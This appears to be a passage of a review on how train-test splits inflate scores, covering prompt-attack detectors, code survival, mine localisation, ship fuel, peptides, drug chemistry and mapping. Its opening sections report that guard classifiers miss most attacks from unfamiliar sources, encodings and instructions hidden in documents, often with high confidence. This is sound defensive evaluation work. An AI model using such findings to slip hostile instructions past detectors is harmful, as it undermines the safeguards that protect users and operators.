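The model seems to have learned to treat the disguise itself as an attack. Akhi wrote new prompts with unfamiliar encodings, half malicious and half harmless. With the 24 examples, the model caught 96% of the malicious ones, up from 23%, but passed only 9% of the harmless ones, down from 92%. The training data contained no harmless text in such forms. Holding out attack types wouldn't have revealed this problem if the test set had contained only ordinary harmless prompts.

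### Shuffled and source-separated tests

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) split data from nine sources of jailbreaks and harmful requests in two ways. They either shuffled all the prompts before splitting them, or trained on four sources and tested on the other five. The first three classifiers in the table use the frequencies of words and short character sequences, and the last two are fine-tuned language models.

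| Classifier | F1, shuffled | F1, separate sources | Attacks caught, separate sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (words) | 0.964 | 0.424 | 27.0% |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.968 | 0.412 | 26.0% |
| Random forest | 0.960 | 0.114 | 6.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 0.645 | 47.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.974 | 0.795 | 66.5% |

Attacks made up 55% of the shuffled test set and 97% of the source-separated one, where flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.985. The higher share of attacks should have raised F1, which makes the fall more striking. However, the source-separated set has only 100 harmless prompts, so it gives little information about false alarms.

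A sixth model, Mamba-130M, scored 0.981 on the separate sources, and Majhi and colleagues conclude that it recognises the intent behind an attack. But they used one trained version of Mamba for both tests. If they trained that version on the shuffled data, its training data included prompts from all nine sources. Gemma's score on the same test set rose to 0.997 when it was trained on the shuffled data, which probably included many of the test prompts.

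### Confidence under attack shift

Majhi and colleagues also built a system that sends cases to Mamba only when LightGBM is uncertain. They report that LightGBM confidently classified 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks from unfamiliar sources, or 72.2%, as harmless. That seems too high, because Mamba later caught 397 of those 2,307 attacks, which means LightGBM was uncertain about them. At most 1,910 attacks, about 60%, can have been confident misses. Even so, sending uncertain cases to a better model doesn't help with attacks that the first model confidently misclassifies.

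In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set a threshold for each of three released detectors so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then kept that threshold for other kinds of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% for jailbreaks to 97% for instructions hidden in documents. On the missed attacks, the detectors' average confidence that the text was harmless was always between 0.99 and 1.00.

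This confidence is nearly constant largely because the thresholds were low, between 0.004 and 0.028. A detector misses an attack only when it gives the attack a probability below the threshold, so its confidence in every miss must exceed 0.972. The detectors were already overconfident before the attacks changed, as they missed 53% to 84% of the attacks in the dataset used to set the threshold.

Biswas reports one detector's calibration on a set of 60 attacks (harmful instructions hidden in documents) and 778 harmless documents. The usual calibration error was only 0.062, but on the attacks alone, the average distance between the predicted probability and 1 was 0.907. A detector that gave every text a probability of zero would have a calibration error of 60/838, or 0.072. When attacks are rare, a detector can therefore have a low overall error and still miss most of them.

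A poorly calibrated detector can still tell attacks from harmless text. Biswas also asked a general language model to judge the prompts. On hidden instructions that changed the model's task, the language model had an AUC of 0.909 but missed 80.5% of attacks at the fixed threshold. A new threshold could catch many of them if the developer had examples to set it with.

In other cases, no threshold works. Shire and Kim (2026) found in *PIDS-Bench* that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on its own held-out data flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts from outside sources. No threshold for any of the three kinds of classifier they tested gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of those prompts. Training on harmless prompts that resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts they had prepared, but most false alarms on the outside prompts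 remained. They chose the prompts to provoke mistakes, so these rates do not estimate false alarms in ordinary use.

### Do the datasets agree on what an attack is?

Part of the gap between datasets may come from differences in how they define an attack. If one dataset labels every harmful request as an attack and another labels only attempts to override instructions, a classifier trained on the second will be scored as wrong on some examples from the first, even if it has learned its task perfectly. In that case p(y | x) differs between the datasets as well as p(x).

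Definitions of a prompt attack differ. *PromptShield* (2025) assumes that only text an application has combined with outside data can carry a prompt injection, so it counts ordinary conversations as harmless. Majhi and colleagues found that Llama Guard, which looks for harmful content, scored zero on their jailbreak tests. They call this a mismatch of categories, because telling a model to ignore its instructions is not in itself harmful content. Their source-separated test may have a similar problem, since AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the held-out sources, contain plain harmful requests instead of jailbreaks.

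People also disagree when they use the same definition. According to *PAM* (2025), agreement between the three annotators of the safety dataset WildGuardMix was 0.50 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *JavelinGuard* (2025) gives an example from a related test set, where a request about translating a historical novel is labeled "jailbreak", apparently because it tells the model to override previous requests.

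Disagreement over definitions can't explain all of the gap. Ordinary office emails are harmless under any of these definitions, yet Fomin's classifier wrongly flagged 17% of them when the dataset containing them was left out of training, compared with 1% on the official test set. Most of the other emails in the training data contained attacks, so the classifier had probably learned to treat the email format as a sign of an attack. Akhi used one labelling rule throughout, and the model still missed most of the encoded attacks.

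Biswas checked whether the missed attacks were real by trying the hidden instructions on two small language models. About 40% worked, and for the two larger detectors, the missed ones worked about as often as the caught ones, so the misses were not mainly harmless text mislabeled as attacks. But Biswas had first removed parts of the source dataset, BIPIA, in which the inserted text was an ordinary request, such as a request to recommend a book. BIPIA is also the largest dataset in Fomin's collection. If Fomin's sample includes such requests, some of the detectors' errors on it may be reasonable disagreements about what counts as an attack.

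Relabelling the same prompts under one definition would separate the effect of inconsistent labelling from that of differences in the prompts. An evaluator would run the random split and the leave-one-dataset-out test with the original labels, then retrain and repeat both with the shared labels. If the gap between the two tests were 20 points with the original labels and 12 with the shared ones, about 8 points would come from inconsistent labelling and the other 12 from differences in the prompts. The people or models assigning the new labels shouldn't be told which dataset a prompt came from, or they might reproduce its labelling conventions.

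*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) shows that relabelling on this scale is possible. Its benchmark, GuardZoo, uses several language models and human reviewers to sort 32,460 examples from nine safety datasets into 15 shared categories. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) measures the effect of definitions directly by comparing six published definitions and human labels on the same 392 conversations. They differed on only 3 to 20 cases per 1,000 for hate speech, but on more for non-violent crime.

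A check that takes less work is to look for copies of a prompt that have different labels in different datasets. Goehausen and Sousa do this, then correct the labels by hand. The check can show that datasets disagree, but it misses disagreements over prompts found in only one dataset. Fomin found many exact copies across datasets, but all were harmless prompts shared between datasets that contain no attacks, so they revealed no conflicts.

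Adding a few examples from the held-out dataset to the training data would teach the classifier both how the dataset's prompts look and what its creators count as an attack. Even if accuracy recovered, it would still be unclear whether unfamiliar prompts or a different definition of an attack had caused the drop.

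## How much do scores and model rankings change when the same data are split in several ways?

If a model scores 0.95 on a random split of one dataset and 0.70 on a time-based holdout of another, the difference may come from the data rather than the split. Splitting one dataset in several ways removes this problem, although the test examples and the amount of training data may still differ. In earlier comparisons of this kind, the effect on rankings varied. Holding out whole documents lowered the scores of three models of protein relations by about 13 points each but left their order unchanged, and XGBoost stayed near the top of *TabReD*'s time-based ranking. However, LayoutLMv3 fell from second place to last when tested on an unseen form layout.

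### Scores under increasingly strict splits

Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, tracked how long 32.5 million lines of code lasted in 120 software projects. Programmers add lines in commits, which are sets of changes saved together, and each project keeps its files and their history in a repository. Gurov trained decision-tree models on up to 196 features of a line, its author, its file and the commit that added it. All the features were known when the line was added.

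A line counted as removed if it disappeared with its file, or in a commit that deleted more than 20 lines of that file. Gurov measured the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of lines in which the model gives the higher risk to the line that was removed sooner. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

Gurov took the lines added in one half-year and divided them in half in several ways. Concordance for removal was 0.83 when lines from the same file stayed together, and about 0.75 when lines from the same commit or the same directory did. A model trained only on lines from before that half-year scored 0.72 on the lines added during it. That model could learn from all earlier years, so a lack of training data probably doesn't explain its lower score.

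Keeping whole repositories together gave the lowest concordance. That split tests whether a model works on a project it has never seen. A team that wants predictions for its own code can train on its own history, so 0.72 is the more relevant figure for that team.

Gurov repeated the forward test at five cutoffs, and 0.72 was the most favourable result. Concordance for removal ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, depending on which projects were deleting code at the time. A model can also raise its concordance just by identifying the projects that delete the most code. When Gurov removed this effect by comparing only lines from the same project, concordance was 0.71 on the file split and 0.61 on the forward test, so the forward test cut the apparent advantage over guessing by about half.

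Gurov attributes the high score on the file split mainly to shared origin, because lines added in one commit have the same context and often the same outcome. Gurov first thought that shared removals explained the score, since a single removal could supply both training and test lines. The 100 largest removals accounted for 44% of the lines from one half-year that programmers deleted within a year. But keeping all lines from each removal on the same side of the split lowered concordance only to 0.77. Keeping commits together lowered it slightly more, even though one removal could still include lines from both sides.

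The two explanations are hard to separate. When several lines from one commit are later removed, about two thirds of them are removed together in a single commit. Putting all the lines from one removal on the same side of the split therefore also keeps together many lines that were added together. The difference between 0.77 and 0.75 is also small.

Gurov ran the same test on local revision, where a programmer deletes or rewrites a line as part of a change to at most 20 lines of the file. The forward test lowered concordance by about 0.06, compared with 0.11 for removal. Averaged over the five cutoffs, the models scored 0.74 for local revision and 0.63 for removal. A file split alone would have made removal look highly predictable, and an early version of Gurov's work reached an AUC of 0.92 that way. Gurov also reviewed 22 published studies of how long code lasts, three of which built predictive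 models. None of the three tested its models forward in time.

*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) reports larger drops with smartphones in an old silver mine. Ore distorts the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently in each part of the mine. A neural network receives up to 14 seconds of magnetic readings and chooses among 95 classes, most of which combine a place with a walking direction.

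The metric was macro-averaged precision, the average of the precision for each class, with all classes weighted equally. A class the model never predicts counts as zero. Random guessing would score about 0.01.

Platte and colleagues trained 112 configurations, each a combination of inputs and settings, on three splits. The median precision was 0.992 on a random split, 0.797 on a phone that had supplied no training data, and 0.532 on a person who had supplied none. The last split also held out the person's phone, so it tested a new person and a new phone together.

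The typical configuration's score dropped less than those medians suggest. Relative to each configuration's own random-split score, the median drop was 0.143 on a new phone and 0.413 on a new person. In a fifth of the configurations, precision was no lower on the new phone than on the random split.

The high random-split scores come partly from the way the researchers cut up the recordings. If each window contains L readings and a new window starts every s readings, neighbouring windows share

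(L − s) / L

of their readings. With L = 700 and s = 1, the overlap is 99.86%, so nearly every test window has an almost identical copy in the training set. In 14 matched pairs of configurations, starting a window every 100 readings instead of every two lowered the random-split score by a median of 0.256. Some of that drop may come from having fewer windows to train on.

### When the best model on a random split is not the best choice

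A lower score matters less if the same model still comes first. To check whether the rankings changed, Platte and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

Over all 112 configurations, the random-split ranking had a correlation of 0.33 with the ranking on a new phone and 0.30 with the ranking on a new person. This weak agreement came entirely from 16 configurations whose only input was magnetic field strength and which scored near zero on every split. Without them, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.11. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, the correlations were −0.56 and −0.65, so the best of these on the random split tended to do worst on new phones and people. The new-phone and new-person rankings had a correlation of 0.82 with each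 other when the 16 near-zero configurations were left out.

The reversal occurred partly because some configurations also received the phone's orientation. In the silver mine, adding orientation to the three components of the magnetic field raised precision by a median of 0.167 on the random split but lowered it by 0.087 on a new phone and 0.049 on a new person. In a second mine, the changes were +0.010, −0.202 and −0.174. Orientation reflects how someone held the phone, so it presumably helps a model recognise a particular recording. A developer who chose inputs by their random-split scores would have included orientation.

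Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, found that the ranking of two families of models reversed completely when the data were split differently. The models predicted the fuel consumption of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker from its speed, its draft (how deep it sits in the water), the wind and the waves. The data contained about 3.88 million records, taken once a second between August 2024 and June 2025.

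They scored the models by R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of a constant prediction:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the actual value, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average of the actual values in the test set. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The table also gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, in litres per hour. Ridge regression is a linear model that discourages large coefficients.

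| Model | R², random | R², chronological | RMSE, random | RMSE, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.99 | −0.36 | 17 | 188 |
| XGBoost | 0.98 | −0.10 | 23 | 169 |
| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.84 | 77 | 65 |

Both splits used 80% of the records for training. Under the random split, almost every test record was made within a second or two of a training record, which the tree-based models could exploit. Repeating the random split ten times did not reveal the problem, since each model's RMSE varied by less than 0.1 litres per hour. Ridge regression did slightly better on the later records, so the test period probably wasn't unusually hard to predict.

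Unlike a linear model, tree-based models cannot predict values outside the range they saw in training. They also relied heavily on draft, which varied during training but stayed constant throughout the chronological test period, so it could no longer help them distinguish records.

The table shows results with default settings, which exaggerate XGBoost's failure. After tuning, its R² on the chronological holdout ranged from −0.004 to 0.688, depending on how the researchers split the training data to choose the settings. Ridge regression still had a lower error in all nine comparisons with tuned XGBoost. But the data cover one ship for less than a year, and Chittamuru and colleagues think data from more ships, seasons and loads might narrow or reverse the gap.

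The best model also changed in a study of computing jobs. In *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction*, Shafin and Ahmed (2026) used 347,611 jobs from a French computing grid to predict how long a job would run from information available when a user submitted it. On random folds, the best model was a nearest-neighbour method, which bases its prediction on the most similar training jobs, with an R² of 0.700. When they trained on the first 80% of jobs and tested on the rest, linear regression was the best of the conventional models, with an R² of only 0.085. CatBoost, a tree-based method designed to handle categories such as user names, reached 0.239 after tuning.

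Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, did best on users missing from the training data, at 0.133. The nearest-neighbour method was again the best on programs missing from the training data, at 0.207. These figures cover only the best model on each split, so they don't show how much any one model's performance dropped.

Shafin and Ahmed also tested six simple predictors on a random split and a time-based split. Each predicts a job's running time from jobs submitted earlier. Unlike a median, a moving average gives more weight to the most recent jobs.

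| Basis of the prediction | R², random | Rank | R², by time | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average, same user | 0.638 | 1 | −0.157 | 4 |
| Moving average, same program | 0.305 | 2 | −0.031 | 2 |
| Median, same user | 0.131 | 3 | 0.064 | 1 |
| Median, same group of users | −0.177 | 4 | −0.078 | 3 |
| Median, all jobs | −0.311 | 5 | −0.300 | 6 |
| Median, same program | −0.315 | 6 | −0.298 | 5 |

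The user's moving average probably does well on the random split because people often submit similar jobs one after another, and some of them end up in the training set. The time-based split probably understates this predictor's accuracy, because its history stops when the test period begins, while a scheduler in use could update the average whenever a job finished. The random split overstates its accuracy, because the predictor can use the running time of any training job submitted earlier, even one that was still running when the new job arrived.

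### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Kendall's tau (τ) measures agreement by looking at every pair of models:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones, and the share of pairs that swap places is (1 − τ)/2.

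The six job predictors form 15 pairs. Ten keep their order when the split changes and five swap, which gives τ = (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. Three of the five swaps involve the user's moving average. Another involves two predictors with almost equal scores on both splits, so it matters little in practice, but it lowers τ as much as any other swap.

*Beyond IID* uses the same measure to show the effect of splitting grouped data at random. Its benchmark, BeyondArena, compares 11 models on 142 datasets. Each dataset has the kind of split that suits its intended use, which is random for 103, time-based for 21 and grouped for 18. TabICLv2, a pre-trained model for tables that needs no further training on each new one, ranked highest on the datasets with random splits. RealMLP, a neural network that the researchers tuned on each dataset, ranked highest on both the time-based and the grouped ones.

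The datasets also differ in other ways, so that contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the split. For example, 57% of the time-based datasets have more than 100,000 training rows, and pre-trained models do worse on large datasets. After the researchers adjusted for size and other properties, time-based splits no longer significantly affected the best pre-trained model's rank, but grouped splits still did. The ranking on grouped data is uncertain, because only about 5% of the comparisons between methods on those datasets were statistically significant.

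The researchers therefore also split two of the grouped datasets at random and tested six of the models on them. One dataset, musk, describes molecules, with several rows for different shapes of the same molecule. The other is about the running times of algorithms. The τ between the rankings on the grouped and random splits was 0.60 for musk and 0.49 for the running times. If no models tied, about a fifth of the pairs of models changed order for musk and about a quarter for the running times.

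The scores changed too. On the musk dataset, almost every model's error fell to about zero when rows from the same molecule could appear in both the training and test sets. Predicting the running times became much easier, though not trivial.

When nearly every model makes almost no errors, tiny differences decide the ranking. Agreement on musk may therefore be low because the random split was too easy for its scores to distinguish the models, rather than because it favoured the wrong ones. The researchers present the two datasets as examples, so the results don't show how much rankings usually change.

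### A lead that shrinks as the split becomes stricter

In the peptide study from *Refnd*, the neural network beat the linear model when the split did not group similar peptides. Its lead shrank when the researchers kept similar peptides on the same side of the split with MMseqs2, and it lost the lead when they did so with their own method, Refnd. Both methods used a limit of 50% on sequence identity, the share of matching amino acids when two sequences are lined up. Refnd enforces the limit more strictly by linking similar peptides directly and then removing any training peptide still linked to a test peptide. The models had the same amount of training data on all three splits.

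The scores are Pearson correlations between predicted and actual potency. A correlation of 1 means the two follow a straight line exactly, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

| Model | Random | MMseqs2 | Refnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.599 | 0.553 | 0.516 |
| Small neural network | 0.664 | 0.575 | 0.505 |
| Network's lead | 0.065 | 0.022 | −0.011 |

The linear model scored slightly higher on the strictest split, but this is best treated as a tie. Each model's score had a standard deviation of almost 0.04 across ten repetitions, more than three times the difference between the two models' scores.

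The researchers also grouped the test peptides from one random split by similarity to their closest training peptide. For the 1,494 test peptides that were at least 80% identical to a training peptide, the correlation was 0.631 for the linear model and 0.729 for the network. For the 231 that were at most 50% identical to any training peptide, the correlations were 0.448 for the linear model and 0.498 for the network. The network's lead was about half as large on these less familiar peptides, whereas it disappeared with Refnd. With only 231 peptides from one split, the remaining lead of 0.05 could be due to chance.

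### Why the gaps cannot be averaged

The drops in these studies can't be compared directly because the metrics have different scales. A random ranking has a concordance of 0.5, so the code model's fall from 0.83 to 0.72 removes a third of its advantage over chance. In the mine study, chance gives a macro-averaged precision near 0.01, so the larger fall from 0.992 to 0.797 removes only a fifth. R² has no lower limit, and the random forest's fall of 1.35 on the ship data would dominate any average that included it.

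Comparing the same metric across different test sets can also be misleading. In the study of computing jobs, the best R² was lower for new programs (0.207) than for later jobs (0.239), but so was the average error (about 17,700 seconds compared with 27,000). R² measures errors relative to how much running times vary within each test set, so a higher R² doesn't guarantee smaller errors.

The table therefore gives each study's results in its own metric. Scores appear in the same order as the splits.

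| Domain | Splits | Metric | Scores | Did the ranking change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of code lines | By file; by commit or directory; forward in time | Concordance | 0.83; about 0.75; 0.72 | Not tested, since the model stayed the same |
| Position in a mine | Random; new phone; new phone and person | Median macro-averaged precision | 0.992; 0.797; 0.532 | Yes, it tended to reverse among the 83 configurations above 0.95 on the random split |
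| Ship fuel | Random; chronological | R² | Random forest 0.99; −0.36. XGBoost 0.98; −0.10. Ridge 0.80; 0.84 | Yes, ridge regression overtook both tree-based models |
| Running times of grid jobs | Random; time-based | R² | User's moving average 0.638; −0.157. User's median 0.131; 0.064 | Yes, τ = 0.33 for six simple predictors |
| Musk molecules | Random; grouped | Prediction error | About zero for almost all models; higher | Yes, τ = 0.60 |
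| Running times of algorithms | Random; grouped | Prediction error | Low; much higher | Yes, τ = 0.49 |
| Peptide potency | Random; MMseqs2; Refnd | Pearson correlation | Linear 0.599; 0.553; 0.516. Network 0.664; 0.575; 0.505 | The network's lead shrank to a tie |

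## Does a holdout score predict performance on new data?

A holdout score is usually lower than a random-split score, but it isn't necessarily a better forecast of performance on new data. Part of the drop may have causes other than unfamiliar dates, templates or documents. Even if unfamiliarity explains the whole drop, the test may be harder or easier than the model's actual use. To check the forecast, researchers need data from that use, which they seldom have. In a few fields they do have later measurements or independent samples, and in a simulation they can calculate the true error.

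### Harder examples or unfamiliar ones?

A holdout may differ from a random test set in difficulty and label frequencies, as in several of the earlier comparisons. It may also leave less data for training. If one supplier sent half of a company's invoices, holding out that supplier's layout halves the training set.

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) included a control for difficulty in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of tasks with dated examples. They trained one model on an early period and another on merged training data from all periods, then tested both on the same late examples. If the late examples were simply harder, the second model should do badly on them too.

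One task was to sort headlines from the news site HuffPost into 11 categories, with 2015 as the cutoff. Two others were to predict whether a hospital patient would die in hospital or return within 15 days, based on the patient's diagnosis and treatment codes. The training data for these two tasks came from 2008 to 2013. The table gives AUC for deaths and accuracy for the other two tasks, in per cent.

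| Task | Trained on early data, tested on early examples | Trained on early data, tested on late examples | Trained on all periods, tested on late examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline category | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Return to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |

If A, B and C are the three scores in a row, the drop from early to late examples has two parts:

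A − B = (A − C) + (C − B).

A − C measures how much harder the late examples are for a model that has trained on their period, and C − B measures how much the later training data helped. For headlines, 1.3 points of the 9.0-point drop come from harder examples and 7.7 from missing later data. For deaths, the whole 18-point drop comes from missing later data.

In the third task, by contrast, training on all periods lowered accuracy by 4 points, so there is no sign that old training data caused the original 12-point drop. Later patients may have been harder to predict, or the share who returned may have changed. Label frequencies changed over time in every Wild-Time dataset.

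The control's merged training set is larger, so part of any gain may come from having more data. Yao and colleagues also don't say, when describing the control, whether they kept the late test examples out of the merged training set. In a drug dataset they considered for the benchmark, each year's test set contains all of that year's examples, including those assigned to training. If the control had the same overlap, the model could have memorised some answers. Memorisation probably didn't help much, because the model's scores on late examples were no better than the early model's scores on early ones.

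The general rule is to keep the test examples fixed and change only the training data. To measure how much an unfamiliar layout lowers the score, a developer can train two models on the same number of examples, with that layout in only one training set. The developer then tests both models on the same new pages in that layout. *We Can Detect Your Bias* used such a design for news outlets. Outside evaluators can't retrain a large language model, which is one reason a lower score on data from after its training cutoff is hard to interpret.

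### Language tasks: hard splits against new samples

A controlled comparison can show how much performance drops on unfamiliar cases in one test set, but not whether future cases will be equally unfamiliar. Researchers in natural language processing have argued about which split better predicts performance on new data. Many of their datasets come with a shared standard split, often based on the order of publication. In 2019, Kyle Gorman and Steven Bedrick showed in *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits* that systems ranked differently on a standard split than on random ones. They argued for using random splits with significance tests to establish whether one system is really better than another.

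Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that this works only if the annotated collection represents the text on which people will use the system. They tested seven tasks:

- tagging words with their part of speech;
- identifying a word in a sentence from BERT's representation of the sentence;
- detecting from the same kind of representation whether two neighbouring words have been swapped;
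- writing headlines;
- estimating the quality of machine translations;
- predicting the emoji in a tweet;
- sorting news headlines by genre.

For each task they made random splits and two kinds of deliberately hard split. For the length split, they put roughly the longest tenth of the sentences in the test set. For the adversarial split, they picked an example at random and put its nearest neighbours in the test set, which made the test set very different from the training set. They compared the results with scores on new samples from similar sources, on which users would expect the system to work. The new samples were tweets from the day after the training period for the emoji task, and articles from the news agency Xinhua for a part-of-speech tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal.

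Random splits gave too optimistic a score on all seven tasks. The length splits were still too optimistic on five and the adversarial splits on four. The largest miss was on swapped words, where the score was the share of a guessing baseline's error that the system removed:

r = (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b),

with p_s the system's performance and p_b the baseline's. The system removed 81% of the error on random splits and about 70% on both kinds of hard split, but only 45% on the new samples.

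The random splits also gave a higher score to the tagger that did worse on the new sample. Removing a final layer that scores whole sequences of tags lowered the tagger's score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits, but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample.

The new samples are also holdouts, since three come from later dates in the same collection and most of the others come from a different source. The results therefore support holding out dates or sources, but not necessarily long sentences, because users may never encounter the change that a long-sentence holdout imitates. The new samples may also have been harder. Søgaard and colleagues acknowledge that differences between annotators could explain the tagging result.

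Hard splits can also underestimate performance on new data. The emoji system scored −0.04 on the adversarial split, worse than the guessing baseline, but 0.09 on the new sample. On average, scores on the adversarial splits were still the closest to scores on the new samples, with less than half the mean squared difference of the random splits. Søgaard and colleagues recommend collecting several independent test sets or, failing that, using several biased splits instead of several random ones.

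Their results don't rescue the standard split that Gorman and Bedrick had criticised. It was too optimistic on all five tasks that had one.

### Drug chemistry: scaffolds, dates and later measurements

Drug companies use models to predict properties of compounds, such as how well they dissolve or how strongly they block a protein. The companies keep making and measuring new compounds, so they can check how good their earlier predictions were. Chemists often make many variants of a promising molecule, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set.

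A common alternative is a scaffold split, which keeps all molecules with the same scaffold on the same side of the train-test split. A molecule's scaffold is its rings and the chains connecting them, without the side chains, so it is a template in the same sense as an invoice layout. Aspirin and paracetamol, for example, have the same scaffold, a single benzene ring.

In 2013, Robert Sheridan of the drug company Merck compared several kinds of split with true prospective prediction. Sheridan, Liaw and Tudor (2021), in *Light Gradient Boosting Machine as a Regression Method for Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationships*, summarise his finding that R² (the squared correlation between predicted and measured values) from a time-based split estimated prospective R² better than R² from any random split. In their own work, they train on the first 75% of the molecules Merck tested and hold out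 the last 25%. Such splits are hard to make outside companies because public datasets rarely record when a molecule was tested.

Yang, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction*, examined whether a scaffold split could substitute for a time-based one by testing a neural network on four datasets from the drug company Amgen and one from Novartis. The time-based split was significantly harder than the random split on three of the five datasets, while the scaffold split was significantly harder than the random split on only one. On average, though, scaffold-split scores were closer to the time-based scores than random-split scores were.

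Yang and colleagues therefore recommend scaffold splits only where dates are missing. They warn that the comparison is noisy because each dataset has a single time-based split. Their scaffold split also always puts the largest scaffold groups in training and leaves the rarer ones for testing, which alone may make the test harder.

In their data, splits by date were sometimes harder than splits by scaffold, whereas Sheridan found a split by chemical class harder than one by date. If Sheridan's date split gave a nearly accurate estimate of performance on new data, the class split probably gave one that was too low.

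A toxicity benchmark from September 2026 adds many newer models. Suárez-Barro, Vidal Aguiar and Lama Penín (2026), in *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery*, ran 21 models on nine datasets with four splits. Besides random, scaffold and time-based splits, they used a "maxmin" split, which chooses test molecules that are as different as possible from the other molecules. They scored the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

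MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP and TN count the toxic and safe molecules that a model classifies correctly, FP counts false alarms and FN counts toxic molecules that it misses. A perfect model scores 100% and guessing scores 0. Averaged over all 21 models, MCC was 38% on random splits, 34% on scaffold splits, 31% on maxmin splits and 28% on time-based splits. One reason why scaffold splits are easier than maxmin splits may be that two scaffolds can be nearly identical and still count as different.

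The best model also changed with the split. KPGT, which was pretrained on a large collection of molecules, was clearly first on the maxmin split but third on the time-based one, behind GeoDILI and 3MTox. Suárez-Barro and colleagues suggest that newer molecules fit less well with the established chemistry KPGT had learned.

However, the change in rank depends on one dataset, ClinTox, which contains very few toxic molecules. KPGT had an AUC of 0.91 but an MCC of −1% on ClinTox's time-based split, so it ranked molecules well but its yes-or-no predictions were no better than guessing. KPGT was slightly ahead of GeoDILI, at 38.8% to 38.1%, when averaged over the other eight datasets.

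The benchmark has no later measurements to compare with. It shows which splits are harder, but it can't show which gives the best forecast.

Kearnes (2020) points out in *Pursuing a Prospective Perspective* that even a time-based split differs from real use. Chemists chose the later compounds in the test set without the new model, and they will make different compounds once they start using it. In Kearnes's words, such a split shows how a model will perform "if it is never used in the decision-making process".

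If chemists make only the 100 compounds that a model ranks highest out of 1,000 candidates, those 100 will include many that the model overrates. They will probably also vary less in strength than the full 1,000, which tends to lower R² even if the typical error stays the same. Kearnes recommends letting the model select compounds for real experiments and comparing the results with those of the existing selection process. This tests the whole process of choosing compounds, including the chemists' judgement, but costs far more than splitting old data.

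### Side effects: when a time-based split is too easy

Morita, Mizuno and Kusuhara (2022), in *Investigation of a Data Split Strategy Involving the Time Axis*, compared random and time-based splits for predicting the side effects of drugs. They used 451 drugs, eight groups of side effects, six learning methods and nine kinds of input, such as chemical structure, gene activity and known links to proteins. In the time-based split, models trained on 361 drugs and were tested on the 90 that reached the market after about October 1998. The random splits used training and test sets of the same sizes, so a lack of training data can't explain the difference in results.

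Random splits gave a higher AUC for six of the eight groups. The gap was largest for disorders of the liver and bile ducts, where the median gap was 0.072. The exceptions were metabolic and blood disorders. For metabolic disorders, most AUCs were close to 0.5 on either split, so they had little room to fall. The general pattern was the same when the researchers moved the cutoff to January 1993.

By several measures of chemical similarity, the later drugs were about as close to the earlier drugs as the earlier drugs were to one another, so a check for unfamiliar molecules would not have predicted the drop in AUC.

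For liver disorders, the result reversed with one input, SemMed, a database of statements that software extracted from medical abstracts. All six learning methods had a higher AUC on the time-based split when they used it. The most useful SemMed features were links to proteins that researchers had already connected with liver injury. Morita and colleagues suspect that some of these links entered the literature because researchers were investigating why a drug had harmed patients' livers.

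If so, the cutoff applied to the drugs but not to the inputs, which came from a database compiled years later. The model would then do worse on a new drug than it did on the time-based split.

### Maps: when a holdout is too pessimistic

Researchers in ecology and environmental mapping have made the opposite complaint. They measure something, such as soil carbon, at a limited number of places and train a model to fill in the rest of the map. Nearby places tend to be alike, so a random split lets the model learn from a test point's neighbours. Many researchers therefore use blocked validation, a group split that divides the area into blocks and holds out whole blocks. Some also leave out any training data within a buffer, a strip around the test points.

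Wadoux and colleagues argued in 2021 against using such methods to judge a map's accuracy, because the estimates can be far too pessimistic. Their argument is strongest when the sample points are a random sample of the mapped area. Unmeasured places are then about as close to the nearest training point as randomly held-out points are, so a random split resembles how the model will be used. The same reasoning justified a random split for the analyst looking for past fraud. Blocked validation tests the model at places far from its training points, but the finished map will contain few such places.

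Blocking can also remove a whole kind of terrain from the training data. If the only mountains lie in one block, the model tested on that block has never trained on high ground, but the final model will have, because it trains on all the points.

Defenders of blocked validation reply that samples are often not random and that models are often used outside the sampled area. Ecologists tend to collect data in places that are easy to reach, and they may apply a model to regions where nobody has taken measurements. *Assessing the Performance of Spatial Cross-Validation Approaches* (Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the accuracy of a map from the performance of a model on independent data, and tests methods for estimating the latter.

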